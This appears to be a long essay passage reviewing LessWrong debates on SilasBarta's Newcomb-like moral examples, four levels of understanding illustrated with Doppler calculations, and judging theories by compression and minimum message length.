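The examples about threats come closest to the hitchhiker's problem. Under mutually assured destruction, your enemy stays peaceful only if you would respond to an attack by destroying both sides. Retaliating wouldn't save you after an attack, but the enemy holds back because it expects you to retaliate. Similarly, the crime rate stays low only if you would punish crimes at a net loss to yourself.

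A critic answered that judges punish to deter the next criminal, which is an ordinary effect of punishment. SilasBarta replied that this can't explain why a punishment nobody has ever used still deters, or why past punishments stop deterring once the authorities promise not to punish anyone in future. But the critic's account can explain both cases. People avoid a crime because they expect punishment, a credible threat creates that expectation, and the promise removes it. To tell the two explanations apart, you would need a crime whose punishment nobody else could ever learn about. A judge who still had good reason to punish it would be in the hitchhiker's position.

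### Cheating, shoplifting and other people's choices

In the example about tests, you couldn't show your ability through a test score unless you would give up the chance of a falsely high one. This can't be literally true of one student, because a single cheat hardly affects how well scores reflect ability. A reader suggested replacing the second "you" in several examples with "many people in your society". SilasBarta agreed that the distinction was real but thought the examples still had the structure of Newcomb's problem, since if you would ignore a harm because it falls on others, you probably already live among people who do the same.

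The critic who had defended deterrence thought that invigilators, not students, set the limit on cheating. SilasBarta replied that students could always escalate. If the invigilator checks their hands, they can smuggle in notes, and if the invigilator searches them, a clever student can pass the answers in code. Most students stop well short of this, and SilasBarta thought that part of the explanation had to be that they act as if they took the acausal consequences into account. The critic thought, more simply, that more cheating isn't worth the trouble, and compared SilasBarta's reasoning to claiming that fishermen don't overfish because the fish would disappear, when in fact fishermen often overfish and the fish often disappear.

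How far correlation can take an honest student depends on the numbers. Say that a test is worth b to each student if everyone is honest, and proportionally less as the honest share of the class falls. Cheating is worth an extra g. If you should expect the honest share to be larger by s when you are honest than when you cheat, honesty is the better policy when

sb > g.

If b is 10 and g is 1, your own honesty would have to be a sign that at least ten more students in a class of a hundred are honest. That isn't absurd among close friends with the same upbringing, but for a class of strangers the claim needs evidence, which SilasBarta didn't offer.

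Shoplifting follows the same pattern. Merchants wouldn't offer such good products at such low markups, with so little security, unless you would refrain from stealing even when you could get away with it. SilasBarta marked this example as controversial and added that you might instead behave the same way because of false beliefs about the risk. That alternative undermines the example, since a shopper who doesn't steal because they overestimate the chance of arrest is using CDT with a wrong probability.

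### Copyright and the ungrateful hitchhiker

SilasBarta had already used this kind of reasoning in "Ungrateful Hitchhikers", a political argument about intellectual property on SilasBarta's blog, and calls *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* the non-political follow-up. In the analogy, Omega stands for people who will produce difficult creative works only if the public will respect their exclusive rights, and producing the work is the rescue. Once the work exists, anyone can copy it without using it up. A reader who therefore sees no reason to respect the rights resembles a hitchhiker who asks why they should pay now that they are safe.

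A commenter turned the analogy against copyright. In this version, Omega stands for people who give their work away on condition that others do the same with whatever they build on it. Producing the work again corresponds to the rescue, but paying Omega now corresponds to releasing your own work freely when you could make money by restricting it. The commenter concluded that you can "rationalize anything this way".

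SilasBarta replied that the reversed case lacks the crucial properties. Copyright law already lets creators attach such conditions to free works, whereas without it nobody could restrict access to a work. A creator who wants to profit could also still produce, because the conditions would only keep them from using the free works. The case therefore lacks the subjunctive link that makes the ungrateful hitchhiker's attitude self-defeating. The commenter answered that almost every work draws on freely available ones, so strong enough rights would be self-defeating too.

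SilasBarta points out a real difference, but this doesn't resolve the commenter's wider complaint. In the hitchhiker story, it is stipulated that the rescue depends on the traveller's willingness to pay. Whether authors would write less if readers felt free to copy is a factual question, and neither side can settle it with the analogy.

### How common are the real cases?

Thiago Coelho, who wrote *against newcomb*, made a related complaint in October 2025 about the word "would". He argued that many people cheat successfully and go on to sit further tests, perhaps cheating again, so it is false that they would lose the benefit. SilasBarta had allowed for links that are only probable and for degrees of cheating, which answers the charge of falsehood. But this leaves open how strong a link has to be before it should change your decision, and Coelho is right that the formula treats a loose social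 tendency the same way as Omega's near-certain forecast.

The AI researcher Nate Soares gives a more precise account of why such problems might be common. He says a situation becomes Newcomb-like when information about how you will decide reaches others through a channel you don't control, and they act on it. People constantly judge one another by faces, posture and tone of voice, and these judgements need only be somewhat accurate for a situation to be Newcomb-like.

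Soares's example is a job interview. A candidate who arrives looking confident gets a job worth $100,000. One who looks shy gets nothing, and if a shy-looking candidate then acts boldly, the interviewer laughs, which is as bad for the candidate as losing $10. Once in the room, acting timidly is never worse and may save $10. But candidates who are going to be timid look shy when they arrive, so those who reason this way don't get the job. Boldness is the better policy if the probability that demeanour matches later conduct is above about 0.50003, which is barely better than chance.

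This condition fits the hitchhiker and mutually assured destruction well, but it fits shoplifting poorly because a shopkeeper sets prices for customers as a group, without judging whether any one of them would steal.

Two replies to Soares narrow the claim further. One reader pointed out that, as the smoking case shows, a leaked signal isn't enough unless it would have been different if you were going to decide differently. Another imagined a hitchhiker who hears a new argument for not paying after reaching town. The driver read the hitchhiker's face before the argument came up, so the hitchhiker could act on it without having looked any less honest in the desert.

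Coelho holds that in real life you can always try to fool the predictor and then take both boxes. But Soares described two acquaintances who couldn't hold down jobs. Both thought they were doing the best thing each time they let someone down, but neither could seem reliable while behaving unreliably. Some people can, such as con men, so whether honesty is the better policy depends partly on how well you lie.

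José Luis Bermúdez went further in 2018 and argued that the real-life cases philosophers had proposed all fail. His main argument, as Coelho explains it, is the "tickle defence". A smoker who feels the urge to smoke already knows about it, so smoking gives no further evidence of the hidden predisposition, and EDT no longer conflicts with CDT. Bermúdez added that anyone facing a true Newcomb problem must know their own preferences, because otherwise they couldn't see that the theories conflict. He also rejected the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example, because its players must choose independently, and it stops being a game in the technical sense once you assume they reason alike.

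The tickle defence is strong against hidden causes that work through a desire, but weaker when someone has predicted the result of your deliberation, because knowing what you want doesn't tell you what you will conclude. The point about the Prisoner's Dilemma is largely about names, since SilasBarta could drop the label and still ask what two similar prisoners should do.

Bermúdez was more cautious about voting, which is also on SilasBarta's list. Arif Ahmed, who edited the collection containing Bermúdez's essay, had suggested that people vote because they treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote. The evidence came from a 1992 Canadian referendum, in which students planning to vote Yes expected a larger Yes share than students planning to vote No did. Bermúdez replied that those students might have wanted to join the winning side, and that loyalty and obligation may make voting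 worthwhile in itself.

Other philosophers are less dismissive. Jack Spencer, reviewing Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem*, suggested that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, proposed creating one. An experimenter could offer you the boxes on two successive days and use your first choice to decide what goes into them on the second day. Schwarz thought it would be enough for you to be reasonably confident that the experimenter had predicted your choice. He also doubted that it matters how easily such cases arise, as long as we understand what one would involve.

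In the talk *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued that realistic cases are rare and that we can often handle them by changing other parts of the description, without settling which decision theory is right. This seems to work for shoplifting. If you count a shopper's discomfort at stealing as a disutility, a CDT agent won't steal either.

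## What did SilasBarta count as understanding, and how does compression bear on it?

In SilasBarta's account of morality, people can be skilled at making good choices but lack the kind of understanding that would let them say what makes those choices good. Five months earlier, in March 2010, SilasBarta had tried to describe this kind of understanding in a LessWrong post, *Understanding your understanding*, which sorts understanding into four levels. LessWrong users often disagreed about whether they understood something, and SilasBarta thought that some of them were using different standards.

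### The four levels

SilasBarta named the levels after LessWrong articles. At Level 0, "Guessing the Teacher's Password", you know the labels other people use, but every outcome seems equally likely to you, so nothing could surprise you. The warning sign is a stock of scientific-sounding terms that yield no predictions. SilasBarta included this level only for contrast and didn't count it as understanding.

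At Level 1, "Shut up and Calculate", you have a model that predicts correctly, but you treat the subject as a separate domain with its own rules. SilasBarta considered this a real accomplishment. At this level, it is tempting to go from "I don't know what it means" to "it doesn't mean anything", and to become proud of not knowing.

At Level 2, "Entangled Truths", your accurate model is connected to the rest of what you know, so you can work out a quantity in one field from facts in another. SilasBarta said the first thing you understood was connected to the rough picture of physics and of other people that humans are born with. Experimenters can reveal this picture by showing babies rolling balls that seem to break physical laws, which confuses the babies. At this level, you risk mistaking a resemblance between two subjects for an explanation, or merging the subjects because they meet at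 one point.

Level 3 takes its name from Yudkowsky's post *Truly Part Of You*. At this level, you would rediscover your models, for the right reasons, if someone deleted them from your memory. You would notice the gap from your other knowledge and use reliable methods to fill it. The main risk is hindsight bias, since once you know an answer, you can easily believe you would have worked it out. SilasBarta added that people who really are at this level have a "fountain of knowledge" and should ask whether they are learning all they can from it.

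The post was popular on LessWrong, with 104 points. One blogger thought it was useful but "entirely unfriendly to the uninitiated", and rewrote the levels for general readers in *Understanding your understanding* (2014).

### The pitch of a passing car

One commenter tried the scheme on the question of why a racing car sounds high-pitched as it approaches and low-pitched as it drives away. The Level 0 answer is "That's because of the Doppler effect." The Level 1 answer is a formula, with a reminder to get the signs right. For a car approaching a listener who is standing still, the formula is

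f = f₀ × v / (v − s),

where f₀ is the frequency the car emits, v is the speed of sound and s is the speed of the car. If the car emits 440 Hz and approaches at 30 m/s, and sound travels at 340 m/s, the listener hears 440 × 340/310, or about 483 Hz. With the wrong sign, the answer is 404 Hz, which is the pitch of the same car driving away. Someone who knows only the formula has no way to notice the mistake.

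At Level 2, you know that the car partly catches up with its own waves. It emits a wave crest every 1/440 of a second and moves about 6.8 cm in that time. The crests would be 77.3 cm apart if the car were parked, so they are 70.5 cm apart when it is moving. They still travel at 340 m/s, so about 483 reach the listener each second. Anyone who pictures this can see that 404 Hz must be wrong, because an approaching car shortens its waves and so raises the frequency above 440 Hz.

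At Level 3, you can derive the formula again if you forget it, which protects you from a subtler mistake. Suppose you half remember the formula, calculate 440 × 370/340 and get 479 Hz. Checking that the pitch has gone up won't reveal the error, but deriving the formula will, because 479 Hz is what you would hear if you drove at 30 m/s towards a parked car. The waves would then keep their full length, and you would meet them more often.

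SilasBarta remembered arguing about the Doppler effect in high school with friends who all knew the equation and considered that complete understanding. SilasBarta didn't count it as understanding. SilasBarta also suggested asking the reverse question, why approaching cars sound low-pitched. Someone at Level 3 would still derive a high pitch and would ask whether you had reported the facts correctly. Another reader suspected that someone at Level 1 would also be confused, if they had the signs right. That seems correct, but this person would have little basis for deciding whether the report or the formula was wrong.

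### Is it really a ladder?

A reader who could explain the shortened waves but didn't know the equation wondered whether this was Level 2, Level 3 or "2.8", and doubted that the levels formed a single line. SilasBarta replied that Level 1 doesn't require an equation, only a model that works, even if you need time to get specific predictions out of it, and that you can be partway through a level. SilasBarta thought someone could complete the levels out of order, though this would be extremely unusual, and had cut the point from the draft to avoid "caveat overload".

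It may not be so unusual. Another reader pointed out that you can easily grasp why the Doppler effect happens without being able to derive the formula. You would know that the pitch rises, and why, but you couldn't say whether it was 479 or 483 Hz. Precision and connection to other knowledge seem to be separate, and one person can be ahead of another in precision but behind in connection.

Other readers noted that false beliefs can be richly connected too, as those of homeopaths and creationists often are. One suggested that replacing a few of a creationist's beliefs with true ones may make the whole set less consistent, which gives the creationist a reason to reject the new ones. SilasBarta's definition excludes such cases because a Level 2 model has to be accurate, but a well-connected false system may feel just like understanding to the believer. SilasBarta's Level 0 question, about what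 you would be surprised to see, is more useful to such a believer than the definition.

One commenter argued that practised curve-fitting can beat deep understanding. An experienced player may judge where a baseball will land better than a physicist can, and someone who has spent years dealing with people may predict their behaviour better than a neuroscientist can. SilasBarta placed both skills at Level 1, but counted experience that linked very different areas of human behaviour as progress towards Level 2.

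The advantage of a higher level is therefore in unfamiliar cases, and it doesn't guarantee better predictions in familiar ones. Suppose you have listened to many slow cars approaching and noticed that a 440 Hz sound rises by about 1.3 Hz for each metre per second of speed. Up to 10 m/s, your rule is accurate to within half a hertz. For a vehicle approaching at 170 m/s, it predicts about 660 Hz, but the listener would hear 880 Hz.

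One reader doubted that anyone could reach Level 3 for all their knowledge, since a person left with only human instincts would be unlikely to reinvent physics. Someone agreed in reply that something has to survive to do the rebuilding, and proposed asking how much a person could recover after losing a given amount. Another reader thought time mattered too, and that someone who would need 10¹⁵ years to rediscover general relativity doesn't understand it at Level 3, even with a sound scientific method.

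### Level 1 savants

In *Open Thread, August 2010* (2010), a LessWrong page for general discussion, SilasBarta returned to the levels and asked readers whether they could teach the hardest parts of their expertise to a reasonably intelligent layperson, given enough time but using only what they already knew. Anyone at Level 2 should be able to, because they can trace the subject back to things the layperson already knows.

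The user zero_call objected that many people excel in a field but teach it badly. SilasBarta called such people "Level 1 savants" and compared them to a computer that turns inputs into the right outputs, or a cat that survives long falls without knowing how. SilasBarta asked why, if they understood the field deeply, they couldn't find another way to explain it when a student didn't follow the first.

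zero_call answered that to explain something to other people you also have to understand those people, and saw no reason why a mathematician should need that in order to understand mathematics. This is a good objection to the teaching test. But SilasBarta had also proposed a test that involves no students. Faced with an anomalous result, could the expert list the assumptions that might be wrong, starting with the shakiest and continuing outside their own subfield? zero_call thought that an expert who taught badly might well pass.

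SilasBarta then conceded that a "Level 3 savant" was possible. This person would hear of an anomaly and immediately point to the right sensor, or to a claim that rests on sources citing one another, but couldn't say how they knew. SilasBarta still thought such a person very unlikely, because being one would require so many separate abilities.

Another user, fiddlemath, argued that teaching requires only enough connections to convey the idea, fewer than full Level 2 understanding requires. SilasBarta agreed that full Level 2 wasn't necessary, but pointed out that a teacher can't assume a layperson will find any particular step easy and so needs alternatives ready. fiddlemath accepted this and added that preparing to teach is a good way to learn new connections. A good lesson may therefore reflect understanding that the teacher gained while preparing it.

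A user called KrisC described teaching sudoku to a co-worker, who was soon regularly finishing puzzles faster than KrisC. But none of about 20 trainees ever drew digital maps as quickly and accurately as KrisC, who couldn't pass on an intuition for approximating curves. KrisC claimed a thorough understanding of map-making, but by SilasBarta's standard that intuition was at Level 1. The moral feelings in SilasBarta's theory seem to be at Level 1 too.

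### Judging theories by compression

SilasBarta used minimum message length (MML), which favours the shortest total description of theory plus data, to prefer one account of parents' motives to another. David Dowe of Monash University, in *MML, MDL, Minimum Encoding Length Inference*, traces the method to a 1968 paper by Wallace and Boulton. To describe data to someone who has never seen it, a sender first states a theory and then sends the data in a code based on that theory. An outcome that the theory gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so expected outcomes take few bits and surprising ones take many. A vague theory is short, but the data then takes many bits to send, while a theory that merely memorises the data is as long as the data itself. If the length of a theory reflects how improbable it was before the data was seen, the theory in the shortest message is also the most probable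 one given the data.

A reader of SilasBarta's post on the levels compared Level 0 to a code that gives every outcome the same length. Such a code leaves the file the same length, while a confident false theory makes it longer. For a yes-or-no question, recording the answer takes 1 bit with a uniform code, but 3.3 bits with a code based on a theory that gave the true answer a probability of only 10%.

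In 2010, LessWrong users discussed a wider use of compression, Daniel Burfoot's proposal to judge scientific theories by how well they compress data. His *Significance of Compression Rate Method* proposes collecting a large database, turning each theory into a compression program, and preferring the theory with the smallest combined size of program and compressed data. This requires no controlled experiments. To compress film from a roadside camera, for example, you would need a theory of what cars look like.

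Burfoot's simplest example is a dictionary. Spelling out a seven-letter word such as "tequila" letter by letter takes about 33 bits. If the program contains a list of 16,000 seven-letter words, 14 bits are enough to identify the right one. But the list counts towards the total, and spelling out all its entries would take about 526,000 bits, so including it reduces the total only if the text has more than some 28,000 seven-letter words. Burfoot wanted very large databases for this reason, and compared the approach to building a factory, which makes sense only if you plan to produce many cars.

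SilasBarta may not have written any of the comments discussed here, though several fit the user's views. One critic complained that the site's readers already accepted MML and that Burfoot had added nothing new. Another asked for a case where the method had worked, and doubted that anyone could turn the main theories of linguistics into compression programs that would satisfy the theories' supporters. In the thread under *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, which opened Burfoot's series, a critic argued that babies share expectations they haven't had time to learn, so human intelligence must combine general reasoning with inborn knowledge. SilasBarta's Level 2 also rests on an inborn picture of the world.

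The most useful exchange was about rules that are roughly right. Lossy compression throws away some detail, but one commenter pointed out that any lossy method becomes lossless, preserving every detail, if you add a list of its exceptions. Suppose a rule correctly predicts 990 of 1,000 bits. You need about 10 bits to say how many exceptions there are and 78 to identify them. That makes 88 bits instead of 1,000, so the rule saves space if you can state it in fewer than 912. A rule that gets only 600 bits right would save about 24 bits, minus the length of the rule.

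Another reader objected that this treats JPEG, an image format that can shrink a picture by 90%, as if it did no compression at all. The exceptions would mostly be detail that nobody can see. The reply was that the data to be explained is the picture as a person experiences it, so only differences that someone would notice should count against JPEG. This is a sensible answer, but it makes the measure depend on who is looking and what they want the picture for.

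Burfoot's proposal was aimed at AI research, where people still disagree about compression in 2026. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Henry Conklin describes work at Princeton on language models. Training turns tens of terabytes of text into a model of some gigabytes, which keeps mainly what helps to predict the next word. Conklin argues that this loss lets models handle new questions because it leaves things that play similar roles close together. *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay written with AI help that LessWrong rejected under its rules on such writing, argues that intelligence isn't compression. For example, replacing a giant table of memorised answers with a shorter program that gives the same answers doesn't produce intelligence. The example shows that a short program isn't enough for intelligence, but it doesn't refute Conklin, whose claim is about systems that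 have to learn from more examples than they can store.

### Where short descriptions and understanding come apart

SilasBarta's post on the levels doesn't discuss compression, so any account of how the two fit together is an inference. Level 1 seems to earn full credit under MML. The Doppler formula is only a few symbols long, and it would compress a table of a million pitches very well even if the person using it had never heard of sound waves. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a post about how two ideal reasoners could come to share categories, points out that theories of description length usually ignore the internal structure of programs. The connections that matter at Level 2 are part of that structure. They shorten the message only when the data covers several subjects, such as echoes, thunder and car horns, that can share a single value for the speed of sound.

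Level 3 also differs from compression in how it treats redundancy. SilasBarta wrote that deep understanding makes much of your knowledge redundant, which is why you can restore what you lose. A good compressor removes redundancy, so it would drop the Doppler formula and keep only the facts about waves that the formula follows from. If one of those facts were then lost, nothing would be left to rebuild it from, so a mind that can repair itself has to store more than the shortest description. MML also doesn't measure how long it takes to work out what a theory implies, so the person who would take 10¹⁵ years to rediscover general relativity would score as well as someone who could do it in an afternoon.
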